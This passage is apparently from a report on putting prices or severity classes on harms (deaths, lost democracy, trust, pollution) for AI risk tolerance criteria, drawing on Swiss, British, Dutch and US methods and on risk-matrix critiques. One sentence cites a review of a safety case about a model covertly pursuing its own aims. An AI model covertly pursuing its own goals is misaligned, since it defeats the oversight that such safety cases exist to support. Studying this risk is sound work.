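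At $14.2 million each, a million deaths cost $14.2 trillion, about half of what the American economy produces in a year. That sum counts each death separately and leaves out the collapse of hospitals, the orphaned children and the fear of another attack. Money is also hard to apply to human extinction, since nobody would be left to hold it.

The Treasury does not price everything. It says the value of defense can't easily be measured in money, so officials usually take the aim of a defense project as given and look for the cheapest way to achieve it. For harms without a price, it suggests working out how large the value would have to be to change the decision. The same method could help with damage to elections or public trust.

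Suppose a safeguard costs $300 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills a million people by 1 in 100,000. It is worth buying if avoiding the pandemic is worth at least

$300 million ÷ 0.00001 = $30 trillion

The standard value puts a million deaths at only $14.2 trillion, so the safeguard fails. It would pass if a million deaths in one disaster were a little more than twice as bad as a million separate deaths, but surveys about small personal risks can't show whether that is true.

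## Putting a price on damage to institutions, trust and elections

Elections and public trust have no market price, and people can't buy a little more of them as they can buy a safer car. Some economists measure how much poorer a country becomes without democracy, while others ask people how much extra income would make up for losing it. At least one government has put a price on lost trust because it needed a figure.

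An invented country makes the results easier to compare. It has 50 million people, 40 million of them adults. The average income is $20,000, and yearly output is $1 trillion.

### Lost output

Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, estimate that becoming a democracy raises a country's output per person by about 20% in the long run. If losing democracy has the opposite effect, the invented country eventually loses

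$1 trillion − ($1 trillion ÷ 1.2) = $167 billion a year

or about $3,300 per person.

The loss would build up slowly. Daron Acemoglu told MIT News that new democracies are not noticeably richer after five or six years, and take about 25 years to become 20% richer. If losses follow the same path, a dictatorship that lasted five years would cost almost nothing by this measure. A criterion that counted only harm in the year after a model's release would miss the loss altogether.

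Estimating the effect is difficult because dictatorships often collapse during recessions. A new democracy therefore starts out poor and then recovers, and a careless analyst could blame democracy for the slump or credit it with the recovery. *Inference in Unbalanced Panel Data Models with Interactive Fixed Effects* (2020) warns about the second mistake. To avoid both, Acemoglu and his co-authors control for lasting differences between countries and for output in the previous four years. Their model first estimates the immediate effect of democracy and then the long-run effect:

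long-run effect = immediate effect ÷ (1 − persistence)

Persistence is how much of a change in output carries over from earlier years. When it is close to 1, small errors in it greatly change the estimated long-run effect. *Mastering Panel 'Metrics* (2019) reports one version with an immediate effect of 1.89% and a long-run effect of 16%, which implies a persistence of about 0.88. If persistence were 0.92, the same immediate effect would grow to 24%. The six versions in that paper put the long-run effect between 16% and 26%. The 95% confidence interval around the 16% estimate is wider still, from about 3% to 29%. For the invented country, that means a yearly loss of between $29 billion and $225 billion.

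The model itself is also disputed. It assumes that democracy has the same effect everywhere and that countries would otherwise have followed parallel trends. *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026) relaxes these assumptions and finds a lower long-run estimate.

Even a perfect estimate would leave out the loss of liberty itself. If a government imprisons journalists, this method counts the harm only to the extent that the economy shrinks. It would price the loss of democracy at zero if democracy had no effect on growth.

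The method also treats a country as either a democracy or not, so it assigns no cost to a disinformation campaign that leaves the country democratic. An analyst could instead estimate how much the campaign raises the risk of democratic breakdown. Each additional percentage point of risk would mean an expected eventual loss of $1.67 billion a year, but the estimate of the added risk would be little more than a guess. The analyst would also have to avoid double counting, because Acemoglu and colleagues attribute part of the growth to better public services and less social unrest, and the criterion may count harm from unrest separately.

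### What people would trade for free elections

Researchers can also use surveys to estimate how much people value democracy. In *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023) surveyed about 2,000 people each in Brazil, France and the United States. Each respondent saw seven pairs of imaginary societies, picked one from each pair and rated both from 0 to 10. The descriptions covered the respondent's own income in that society, average income, inequality, whether the society had free elections and public health care, and whether effort or connections mattered more for getting ahead.

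The researchers varied these features at random, so the average difference in ratings between societies with and without free elections shows how much elections matter to people. Dividing it by the effect of income gives a price:

price of free elections = effect of free elections on the rating ÷ effect of one additional average income on the rating

To give up free elections, people would need extra income equal to 168% of the national average in Brazil, 236% in France and 219% in the United States. For Americans, that is about $13,000 a month.

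Nobody in the experiment was offered such a sum, because the incomes only ranged from 0.8 to 1.25 times the average. The calculation extends a straight line far beyond that range and assumes that every additional dollar matters as much as the one before. A later experiment by the same researchers, *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2026), included incomes of up to 2.8 times the average. Increases beyond about twice the average hardly improved people's ratings, so for some people there may be no income that makes up for losing elections.

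The later experiment, which is not yet peer-reviewed, covered eight countries in spring 2025. The table shows the percentage increase in income that the median respondent would need in exchange for giving up free elections. The third column applies that percentage to the invented country's 40 million adults.

| Country | Additional income needed, as a share of average income | Value of free elections in the invented country, per year | What best predicted people's choices |
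|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 170% | $1,360 billion | Free elections |
| United States | 119% | $952 billion | Free elections |
| Mexico | 90% | $720 billion | Own income |
| South Africa | 80% | $640 billion | Own income |
| Philippines | 67% | $536 billion | Own income |
| India (urban) | 46% | $368 billion | Own income |
| Singapore | 41% | $328 billion | Safety |
| China (urban) | 27% | $216 billion | Own income |

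Even the lowest value is higher than the $167 billion of lost output. The highest is more than the invented country produces in a year. A value can exceed annual output because it measures how much compensation people would demand, which their income doesn't limit.

The American figure is much lower than in the earlier experiment, but this doesn't show that Americans came to care less about elections. The later experiment offered a wider range of incomes and added safety from crime as a feature, and either change could have drawn attention away from elections.

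Adserà and colleagues argue that the price should mostly reflect how much people value elections for their own sake, since the descriptions specify income and health care separately. An analyst could therefore add this price to the lost output without much double counting. Adserà and colleagues do concede that some respondents may see elections as a way to protect things like public health care over time.

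Chu, Williamson and Yeung (2025), in *Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes?*, ran similar experiments in Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States. People in all six countries consistently prioritized living in a safe country with free elections. India's low price in the table is hard to reconcile with this finding, unless the result depends heavily on what else the descriptions include.

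People seem less committed to democracy when they choose between politicians. Several researchers, including Graham and Svolik in *Democracy in America?* (2020), have studied how people choose between candidates who differ in their policies and in their respect for democratic rules. According to Adserà and colleagues' summary of this work, a non-negligible share of voters may support an illiberal politician to get the policies they want.

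The two findings are compatible, because the candidates commit relatively minor violations while the imaginary societies have no free elections at all. Someone who would demand a large sum to give up elections may still overlook a biased electoral commission in return for a tax cut. Most damage from AI would probably resemble the minor violations. If fake recordings mislead 2% of voters in one election, the price people put on losing all free elections is a very poor guide to the damage.

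### Trust and life satisfaction

Trust can fall a little at a time, and surveys already measure it. Economists can estimate its value by comparing how satisfied people are with their lives at different levels of trust and income. They typically fit an equation such as

life satisfaction = constant + b × ln(income) + c × trust + other factors

where trust is 1 for people who say that most others can be trusted and 0 for everyone else. The logarithm means that a 10% raise adds the same satisfaction at any income. The income that would make up for losing trust is then

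compensation = income × (e^(c/b) − 1)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that trust adds 0.3 points on the 10-point scale and that b is 0.6. At the average income of $20,000, the compensation is about $13,000 a year. If AI-generated hoaxes cause 2% of the 40 million adults to stop trusting other people, the harm comes to

800,000 × $13,000 = $10.4 billion a year

The same calculation works for trust in government, with a different survey question.

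This result depends heavily on the effect of income. If b were 0.3 instead of 0.6 and the effect of trust stayed the same, the compensation would be about $34,000 and the total $27 billion. A criterion that counts harm in WELLBYs avoids this problem because it uses only the loss of satisfaction, which is 0.3 points for 800,000 people, or 240,000 WELLBYs a year.

Neither version shows that trust causes satisfaction. Cheerful people may trust others more, and people in safe neighbourhoods have good reasons to be both trusting and satisfied. Analysts can reduce the problem by following the same people over time, but losing a job could still make someone both less trusting and less satisfied.

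Trust can also be misplaced. If an AI tool helps reporters expose a corrupt minister, trust in government may fall, and this method would count that as harm, though it would count none if the government had kept the corruption hidden. The analyst therefore has to decide which losses of trust are bad, and can't do so from the survey data alone.

### Switzerland's price list

The Swiss government puts a price on different kinds of damage so that its national risk analysis can compare earthquakes, epidemics, cyberattacks and riots using a single total for each. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026) sets out twelve kinds of damage and how to convert each into Swiss francs (CHF). A death counts as CHF 7.4 million, based on research into willingness to pay. Disruption to daily life from unrest or a security threat counts as CHF 500 per person per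 day. If it affects a million people for ten days, the total is CHF 5 billion, the same as about 680 deaths.

Experts decide which of eight levels of lost confidence in government best fits a scenario, and the level determines the price. The table shows five of the levels, each with the number of deaths that would have the same price.

| Loss of public confidence | Price in CHF | Equivalent number of deaths |
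|---|---|---|
| A few days, over a matter of medium importance | 27 million | 4 |
| One to a few weeks, over an important matter | 270 million | 36 |
| Several weeks, over an important matter, with mass demonstrations or even strikes | 2.7 billion | 365 |
| Several months, with general strikes | 27 billion | 3,650 |
| Lasting or irreversible, up to the formation of vigilante groups | 87 billion | 11,800 |

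The office bases these prices on property damage, not on research into what confidence is worth to the Swiss. It grades both kinds of harm on eight levels and gives each level of lost confidence the average cost of the matching level of property damage. It prices harm to the country's reputation and violations of its territory in the same way. This is convenient, but it assumes that the fifth level of lost confidence is as bad as the fifth level of property damage, when a common metric is supposed to establish how the two compare.

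Each level costs roughly three times as much as the one below, so an error of one level triples the estimated damage or cuts it to a third. The scale stops at CHF 87 billion, about a tenth of Switzerland's annual GDP, which seems low for an irreversible loss of confidence in the state. The examples for the higher levels are mostly strikes and demonstrations, so experts could easily underrate a loss of confidence in which people quietly stop voting.

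The office values a day without drinking water at CHF 500 per person, but it gives the press a weight of only one-hundredth, so a day without the press costs CHF 5 per person. If an attack cut off access to the press for all nine million residents for 30 days, the lost service would cost CHF 1.35 billion, the same as about 180 deaths. The office would count any loss of confidence separately. It admits that these weights have no scientific basis and that it developed them while applying the method.

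According to the Federal Office for Civil Protection, deliberate attacks mainly affect public order and internal security, so the prices of social damage matter most for them. But the office doesn't estimate the probability of an attack, because it considers attackers too unpredictable. Experts rate each attack's plausibility on a scale from 1 to 5. Multiplying that rating by a sum in francs would be meaningless, because the scale is ordinal. Even with a price for lost confidence, the Swiss method therefore can't be used to calculate the expected harm of an AI-enabled attack.

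### How large would the harm have to be?

For harms without a price, the Treasury suggests working out how large they would have to be to change a decision, which is a form of break-even analysis.

The British government used break-even analysis for the Online Safety Act, which requires online platforms to protect their users. The impact assessment by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *The Online Safety Act* (2024), puts the law's cost at about £3 billion over ten years. To break even, the law has to prevent an average of £345 million of harm a year. That is 1.3% (range 0.9% to 1.7%) of the online harm that officials could price, which implies that the priced harm averages about £26.5 billion a year. *Potential impact of the Online Safety Bill* (2024) reports that an earlier version of the assessment put the break-even point at 2.1%. The Regulatory Policy Committee, Britain's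 independent reviewer, rated the cost-benefit analysis "satisfactory" in its *Online Safety Act 2023 RPC opinion*.

The priced harms include fraud, cyberbullying, hate crime and child sexual abuse, but not disinformation, lost trust or damage to elections, which therefore count as zero in the calculation. The omission hardly matters when the law needs to prevent only 1.3% of the priced harm. But if officials had been able to price only £2 billion of harm a year, the law would have had to prevent 17% of it, and the unpriced harms could have determined whether the law was worth its cost.

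A developer could use the same approach for elections. Suppose a safeguard against election interference costs $200 million a year in the invented country. It pays for itself if it lowers the chance of being without free elections in any given year by at least:

- 1 in 6,800, at the Argentine price
- 1 in 4,800, at the American price
- 1 in 1,100, at the Chinese price
- 1 in 800, if only lost output counts and the loss has had time to build up

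The safeguard is worth buying at any of these prices for the damage if experts think it lowers the chance by 1 in 100, and at none of them if they think it lowers the chance by 1 in 100,000. The choice of price affects the decision only for estimates in between, but experts have no good way of telling a reduction of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000.

The method can also help to test a release against a limit. Suppose the limit is $1 billion of expected harm a year and the harms with a price come to $700 million. The release also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing the country a year of free elections. It exceeds the limit if that year is worth more than

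$300 million ÷ 0.001 = $300 billion

The release fails at every price in the eight-country table except China's. It would also pass if the analyst counted only lost output.

### Citizens and consumers

Critics object that putting a price on elections treats citizens as consumers. Someone who buys a cheaper, less safe car bears most of the risk themselves, but someone who gives up free elections for a higher income also gives up the votes of everyone who refused the deal and of children too young to be asked. People may therefore answer differently when they think about their own household than when they think about what is fair to others. A survey that offers them personal income encourages them to think about their own household.

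Valuing harm in money also gives the rich more weight. In the 2026 experiment, free elections had about the same effect on people's choices whether the societies offered them a high or a low income. But Adserà and colleagues found that people with high hypothetical incomes would need two to four times as much money to give up elections, because each dollar mattered less to them. Adding up these sums therefore counts the attachment of the rich to elections two to four times as heavily as that of the poor. This is especially awkward because elections are supposed to give everyone an equal vote, though income weights like the Treasury's could correct it.

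A price can also fall because the institution has already decayed. People who have never had free elections, or have watched them become a sham, may no longer expect much from them. The low Chinese figure fits this explanation. So does the finding that country of residence accounts for over half of the explained variation in how much people value elections, compared with less than a third for income and safety. But urban Indians, who vote in national elections, also gave a fairly low value, and Argentines gave the highest even though their country was a military dictatorship until 1983. Some Chinese respondents may also have hesitated to criticise their government in a survey. The experiment wasn't designed to explain where these values come from.

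One of its findings, however, is that people who believe their fellow citizens are not ready for democracy value free elections less, even within the same country. If AI-generated propaganda spread that belief, it would damage elections and also lower their measured price, so the harm would look smaller than it was. A criterion can guard against this by using values from surveys taken before the damage and not updating them afterwards.

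Defenders of pricing can reply, as with injuries, that even a rough figure is better than counting damage to elections as zero, as the British assessment did. The Swiss figures are arbitrary, but they make an event that destroys confidence in the state look worse than one that floods a few hundred basements.

Setting a low price on the loss of elections can do more damage than leaving it out of the total, because an analyst who leaves it out can still give elections a separate limit. If the analyst instead values the loss at $167 billion a year, they have accepted that preventing $200 billion of fraud would justify it.

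## Severity classes and explicit weights in industry and national risk assessment

Many risk managers measure each harm in its own unit, such as deaths, square kilometres of polluted lake or months of disrupted government, and decide which amounts are about equally serious. If a harm has no natural unit, they can describe it in words. A regulator can match harms this way at three or four points on a scale, without pricing each harm or setting a separate limit for it. The matches fit into a short table, so critics can identify any that look wrong.

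Some assessors stop at the table. Others give each kind of harm a weight and add up the results.

### A death or $10 million

The US military sorts equipment hazards into four severity categories under its standard MIL-STD-882E. According to slides from NDIA, a defense industry association, a hazard belongs in the top category, "catastrophic", if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental impact or a loss of more than $10 million. Programs must use these definitions unless the Department of Defense formally approves others.

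Under the worst-category rule, an event takes the highest severity class it reaches on any kind of harm. The rule requires no weights or adding up, but it can give the same rating to an accident that kills one person and to one that kills 1,000 and poisons a river.

The threshold for the catastrophic class still suggests an exchange rate between deaths and money. One death or a $10 million loss is just enough to qualify, and $10 million is not far from the $14.2 million that the US Department of Transportation uses as the value of a statistical life. In the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), the suggested threshold was $1 million. The tenfold increase looks like a routine update, since the foreword to the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* mentions the higher dollar values in one line of a list that also includes restored task descriptions.

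Treating the thresholds between severity classes as exchange rates can also mislead. Germany's criteria for reporting industrial accidents, published by the Umweltbundesamt (the federal environment agency), cover a loss of water, electricity, gas or telephone service that lasts more than two hours and adds up to at least 1,000 person-hours. They also cover on-site property damage of at least €2 million. Dividing the second threshold by the first gives an implausible €2,000 for each person-hour without a telephone. The thresholds only determine which accidents companies must report. A table of severity classes works as a common metric only if its makers intended the harms at each level to be equally bad.

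American aviation rules also attach a permitted frequency to each severity class. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a collection of safety limits from many industries, lists these frequencies. A "major" failure, which may injure passengers or significantly increase the crew's workload, should happen less than once in 100,000 flight-hours. The limit is once in 10 million flight-hours for a "hazardous" failure, which may kill a few people, and once in a billion for a catastrophic one. If the regulator considers the three limits equally strict, it treats each class as 100 times as bad as the one below.

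Severity classes of this kind also appear in AI risk assessment. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. The paper counts harm as severe if it involves losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident.

### Averages and worst cases in Britain

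The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a confidential assessment of the country's most serious risks. To compile it, the Cabinet Office has sent departments a spreadsheet with the same impact criteria for every scenario, according to evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). Using the same criteria allows risks as different as a flood and a cyberattack to appear on the same chart.

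Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a "moderate" impact means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. If these figures are read as an exchange rate, two casualties are as bad as one death, whereas in the railway and shipping schemes it takes at least eight serious injuries to equal one death. This may be another case where nobody intended the thresholds as exchange rates.

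Britain has changed how it combines different kinds of harm. The UK government's 2015 *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* scored deaths, illness or injury, social disruption, economic harm and psychological impact from 0 to 5 and averaged the scores. A mass panic that scored 5 for psychological impact and 0 for everything else would have averaged 1, while a regional flood that scored 2 in every category would have averaged 2 and appeared twice as severe.

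The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) instead describes impact as "driven by the most severe consequences" across seven dimensions, which include human welfare, essential services, security and the economy. This is close to the worst-category rule, under which the panic would score 5 and the flood 2. The change matters for harm to institutions, because an average over seven dimensions could easily give a low score to interference in democracy, a new risk in the 2026 register that might kill nobody. But the worst-category rule would rate the panic as highly as a pandemic that scored 5 on every dimension.

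The scale does not cover slow damage. The guide treats the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, like climate change, and officials assess chronic risks by a separate method. AI affects the scores only where it contributes to a sudden event, for instance by making cyberattacks faster and easier.

Canada does less to combine different kinds of harm. According to Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology*, participants discuss each category of impact and vote on its severity, from "limited" to "catastrophic". Separate ratings keep each harm visible, but they leave the reader to decide whether a catastrophe for the environment is worse than one for the economy.

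### A Swiss limit for deaths and polluted water

Switzerland has come closest to a tolerance criterion that covers harms of different kinds. Its Major Accidents Ordinance applies to chemical plants, pipelines and transport routes for dangerous goods. Article 7, in droit-bilingue.ch's *Ordinance of 27 February 1991 on Protection against Major Accidents* (1991), requires an accident to be less likely the greater the need for protection from it. Hösli, Gerber and colleagues (2018), in *Beurteilungskriterien zur Störfallverordnung (StFV)*, the official guidance, turn this principle into numbers. They convert each kind of harm into a severity value, which for deaths is

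severity value = 0.3 × log₁₀(deaths)

Ten deaths score 0.3 and 100 deaths score 0.6. A score of 0.3 or more counts as severe damage. The other harms have similar formulas, and the table shows the amounts of each that produce the same score.

| Kind of harm | Value 0.3 | Value 0.6 | Value 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Injuries | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Polluted lakes and rivers | 1 km² | 10 km² | 100 km² |
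| Lost supply of drinking water from groundwater | 10,000 person-months | 100,000 person-months | 1 million person-months |
| Soil too damaged to use | 0.02 km² for a year | 0.63 km² for a year | 20 km² for a year |

One death therefore equals ten injuries, a tenth of a square kilometre of polluted water, or 1,000 people without their usual water source for a month. The rate for soil changes with the size of the accident, from 2,000 square metres of lost soil per death in the first column to 20,000 in the last, because severity rises more slowly with soil area than with deaths.

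Operators mostly count deaths and damage to water. They count injuries or damage to soil only in special cases, such as a gas that injures people at a small fraction of the lethal dose. The death count excludes the plant's own staff. The scale has no entry for property damage, so a fire that destroyed a billion-franc factory and hurt nobody would score nothing. Hösli and colleagues reason that the law mainly protects property that people depend on, such as homes and waterworks, and that the other indicators already cover those cases.

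To test a plant, the operator draws a chart with severity along the bottom and yearly probability, from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10,000, up the side. For each kind of harm, a curve shows the probability of exceeding each severity value. Two lines divide the chart into unacceptable, transition and acceptable zones. If any part of a curve enters the unacceptable zone, the operator must reduce the risk. In the transition zone, the authority weighs the need for protection against the public and private interest in the plant.

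A hypothetical plant has a 1 in 1 million chance each year of a gas leak that kills 20 people, a 1 in 100 million chance of an explosion that kills 100, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a spill that pollutes 5 km² of a lake. Their severity values are 0.39, 0.60 and 0.51, respectively. The guidance shows its lines on the chart without a formula, so this example assumes that the upper line starts at 1 in 100,000 for a severity value of 0.3 and falls by a factor of 100 for each additional 0.3, and that the lower line is always at one hundredth of the upper line's probability.

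- At 20 deaths, the upper line is at 1 in 400,000. The curve for deaths, which adds the two fatal accidents together, is at about 1 in 1 million there, in the transition zone.
- At 100 deaths, the line is at 1 in 10 million and the curve is at 1 in 100 million, also in the transition zone.
- At 5 km² of polluted lake, the line is at 1 in 2.5 million. The spill is 25 times too likely.

The operator must do something about the spill even though it would kill nobody. With these lines, an accident ten times as large must be a hundred times less likely, so the criterion is stricter about large accidents than a limit on expected harm would be.

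The scale compares harms but doesn't add them. An accident that killed 9 people, polluted 0.9 km² of lake and deprived people of drinking water for 9,000 person-months would score just below 0.3 for each harm, so the authority would not class it as severe. By the table's equivalences, the three harms together are as bad as 27 deaths, which would score 0.43.

#### Where the Swiss scale came under strain

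The lines proved too strict for pollution from existing transport routes. The authorities began trying them in 2001 and found that many stretches could not reach even the transition zone at a proportionate cost unless the operator stopped carrying dangerous goods or moved the risk elsewhere. Existing railways, roads and oil pipelines now need only safety measures whose benefit to the environment exceeds their cost. Hösli and colleagues acknowledge that this can leave high risks in place. New routes must still meet the lines, because planners can choose a safer course for them.

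Comparing costs with benefits required prices for water, and these allow a check on the severity scale. A safety measure is worth up to CHF 0.60 for each litre of drinking water it saves and CHF 750 for each square metre of lake or river. The amounts that score 0.3 then have these values:

- 10,000 person-months of groundwater, or about 110 million litres: CHF 66 million
- 1 km² of polluted lake or river: CHF 750 million

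The two are equally bad on the severity scale, but one is more than eleven times as bad as the other when measured by price. Ten deaths come to CHF 74 million at the price used in the Swiss national risk analysis, which is close to the groundwater figure. Either the scale rates polluted lakes too low or their price is too high. This mismatch would be hard to notice without a second method for comparison.

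The limit for transport routes also applies to each 100-metre segment separately. An authority must order a full study if the yearly chance of a severe accident on one segment is at least 5 in a million, and normally orders none if it is below 5 in 100 million. A route of 100 kilometres has 1,000 segments. If each were just under the higher figure, the chance of a severe accident somewhere on the route would be about 1 in 200 a year. Risks would add up in the same way if a developer set a separate limit for each model, or for each way of misusing it.

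The scale ends at 1, or about 2,150 deaths, far fewer than an engineered pandemic would cause. Hösli and colleagues say that judging larger accidents becomes partly political, which their guidance can't settle, so broad working groups decide instead. Chlorine could kill very large numbers of people if a tank wagon leaked in a city. The railways, the chemical industry, the authorities and the most affected cantons agreed on stricter criteria for it than for other goods.

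### Democracy as one of ten Dutch criteria

The Dutch government went further than the Swiss authorities by adding different harms together. In the National Risk Assessment that it developed in the late 2000s, experts graded each scenario from A to E on ten criteria, including deaths, serious injuries, costs, environmental damage and violation of the democratic system. For the last, they considered which parts of the system, such as political institutions or civil liberties, an event would impair and for how long. Analysts converted the letters into numbers, multiplied them by weights and added them up. They could give every criterion the same weight, then try other weights to see whether the ranking of scenarios changed.

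This includes harm to democracy in the total without pricing it in euros. But the letters form an ordinal scale, so the ranking can depend on which numbers the analysts assign to them. Suppose an explosion gets a C for deaths and a C for costs, while an attack on an election gets a D for democracy and nothing else. If the letters A to E count as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the explosion scores 6 and the attack 4. If each letter counts three times as much as the one below, the values are 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81, and the explosion scores 18 and the attack 27.

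When each severity class covers much larger disasters than the one below, weights that triple at each step are easier to defend than weights that run from 1 to 5. With weights of 1 to 5, two moderate disasters would outweigh one enormous one. But establishing how much worse a class D disaster is than a class C one requires comparing the actual harms, not just adopting a convention for weighting the letters.

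### How to set a weight

Ralph Keeney, who also estimated how many deaths lost income causes, developed a method for such comparisons with Howard Raiffa. *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), their standard work on multi-attribute utility theory, explains when it is legitimate to combine unlike outcomes in a single number. In its simplest form, with two harms,

total harm = w₁ × h₁ + w₂ × h₂

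Each h runs from 0 (no harm) to 1 (the worst outcome in the range under study). The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1.

Suppose a panel wants to compare deaths with blackouts in a country of 10 million people. It first sets ranges of 0 to 1,000 deaths and 0 to 10 days without power, then scores each harm separately from 0 to 1. It treats every death as equally bad, so 200 deaths score 0.2. For blackouts, the analyst asks what length of outage would be half as bad as ten days. The panel says six days, because the first few days are bearable and shortages grow later, so a six-day blackout scores 0.5.

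The weights come from comparing swings, which are reductions from the worst outcome to zero. The panel imagines 1,000 deaths and a ten-day blackout happening together, and decides it would rather eliminate the deaths. The analyst gives that swing 100 points. The panel judges that eliminating the blackout would be worth a quarter as much, so that swing gets 25 points. Dividing each figure by the total of 125 gives weights of 0.8 for deaths and 0.2 for blackouts.

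Two possible events now have comparable scores:

- 200 deaths and no blackout: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16
- 50 deaths and a six-day blackout: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14

The first is slightly worse. The weights also imply that a ten-day blackout is as bad as 250 deaths, and the panel can reconsider its answers if that seems wrong.

#### Why a weight needs a range

Now suppose a colleague extends the range to 100,000 deaths, to make room for larger disasters, and keeps the weights. The first event's score falls to 0.8 × 0.002 = 0.0016. The second scores 0.8 × 0.0005 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1004, more than 60 times as much. A ten-day blackout now counts as much as 25,000 deaths, although nobody on the panel has changed their mind. To preserve the original judgement, the weights would have to change to 0.9975 for deaths and 0.0025 for blackouts.

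A statement such as "deaths matter four times as much as infrastructure" is meaningless without a stated number of deaths and amount of infrastructure. Surveys that ask people to rate the importance of "safety" and "democracy" in general produce weights with the same problem. Equal weights aren't neutral either. In the Dutch method, they make the top grade for deaths count as much as the top grade for harm to democracy, so the comparison depends on where each top grade begins.

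#### When adding is allowed

Adding the scores also requires a condition that Keeney and Raiffa call additive independence. Suppose a coin toss decides which harms a country suffers. In the first gamble, heads means both 1,000 deaths and a ten-day blackout, and tails means neither. In the second, heads means only the deaths and tails means only the blackout. Each harm has a 50% chance in both gambles, so the formula gives each gamble an expected harm of 0.5. Anyone who would rather face the second gamble, perhaps because a country copes better with one disaster than with two at once, can't consistently use the formula.

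A weaker condition is often enough. If the panel's attitude to gambles on deaths doesn't depend on the length of the blackout, and the reverse is also true, it can use

total harm = k₁ × h₁ + k₂ × h₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂) × h₁ × h₂

With k₁ at 0.6 and k₂ at 0.15, the remaining 0.25 applies in full only when both harms are at their worst. The first gamble still has an expected harm of 0.5, but the second falls to 0.375. The additional term should exclude people who die because the blackout closes hospitals, since the death count already includes them.

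Before multiplying scores by probabilities, the analyst has to go beyond the halfway question about blackouts and ask how long a guaranteed blackout would have to last to be as bad as a 50% chance of a ten-day one, because people's attitudes to risk may affect the answer. All this makes the method laborious, and few panels could do it for ten harms without getting tired or inconsistent. But unlike with an unexplained score, anyone can trace a surprising result to a particular range, curve or weight.

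### What a risk matrix can hide

Most organizations that use severity classes put them in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. The color or label of each cell shows how serious the risk is. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.

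One reason is range compression, in which very different risks share a cell. On the chart in Britain's 2026 guide, a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill is in the same cell as a major loss of drinking water. Both have a likelihood of 5–25% and are rated "catastrophic", the top class, which has no upper limit. The likelihoods aren't always comparable either. The guide assesses malicious risks over two years and others over five, so a 10% chance means about 5% a year for a cyberattack but about 2% a year for a flood.

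The American military matrix groups a much wider range of risks together. Its "remote" level covers probabilities from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 over the life of an item. A hazard with a 9 in 10,000 chance of killing 1,000 people is therefore in the same cell as one with a 2 in a million chance of killing one person, even though the first hazard's expected number of deaths is 450,000 times as high.

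A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. The military standard rates a catastrophic but remote hazard as "serious" and a critical but remote one as "medium", where "critical" covers losses from $1 million up to $10 million. Two hazards that cause only financial loss then come out as follows:

| Hazard | Severity and likelihood | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11 million loss with a 2 in a million chance | Catastrophic, remote | Serious | $22 |
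| $9 million loss with a 9 in 10,000 chance | Critical, remote | Medium | $8,100 |

The matrix gives the higher rating to the hazard with the far smaller expected loss.

Such mistakes are most common when severe hazards are rare and mild ones frequent, as they usually are. Cox shows this with a matrix of four cells, where probability and severity both run from 0 to 1 and each axis splits at 0.5. Suppose the two numbers add up to 0.75 for every hazard. A hazard with a probability of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 is rated "medium" because its probability is above 0.5, though its expected harm is only 0.035. One with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is rated "low" because both numbers are below 0.5, though its expected harm is 0.14. Every "medium" hazard on that line has a lower expected harm than every "low" one. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for such hazards, because a manager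 who followed the matrix would do worse than one who chose at random.

Matrices also rate scenarios one at a time. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* notes that a qualitative approach ignores that several accident scenarios often contribute to the total risk. A plant with 50 scenarios, each just inside a tolerable cell, may be intolerable as a whole. An operator could also improve its ratings by splitting one likely scenario into ten less likely ones. The Swiss curves prevent this for each kind of harm because they add up the scenarios' probabilities.

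Defenders of risk matrices have a good answer to part of this criticism. If experts can't tell a probability of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 5,000, putting both in the same class loses little information. A matrix is also quick to use, and people with no training in statistics can fill it in and argue about it. Cox himself recommended using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them.

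Better design can prevent the worst errors. Suppose every class on both axes covers a tenfold range and the score is the sum of the two class numbers, as in shipping's logarithmic index. Two hazards whose scores differ by two or more are then always ranked correctly. If the scores differ by one, the order may be wrong, but then the expected harms differ by less than a factor of ten. This only works if the severity classes extend to the largest disasters, instead of ending in a "catastrophic" class that begins at one death and has no upper limit.

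Assessors should use even a well-designed risk matrix only to choose which risks to examine more closely, because comparing the total risk with a limit requires the probabilities and amounts of harm, which the matrix replaces with classes.

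## Severity classes for AI harms and the exchange rates they imply

Researchers have also built severity classes specifically for AI. Their tables cover discrimination, loss of privacy and harm to elections as well as deaths and financial losses, so the researchers have to decide, for instance, how large a data leak must be to be as serious as a death. As with the American military's categories, the class boundaries imply exchange rates, though most of the researchers never state any.

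### Ten kinds of harm on five levels

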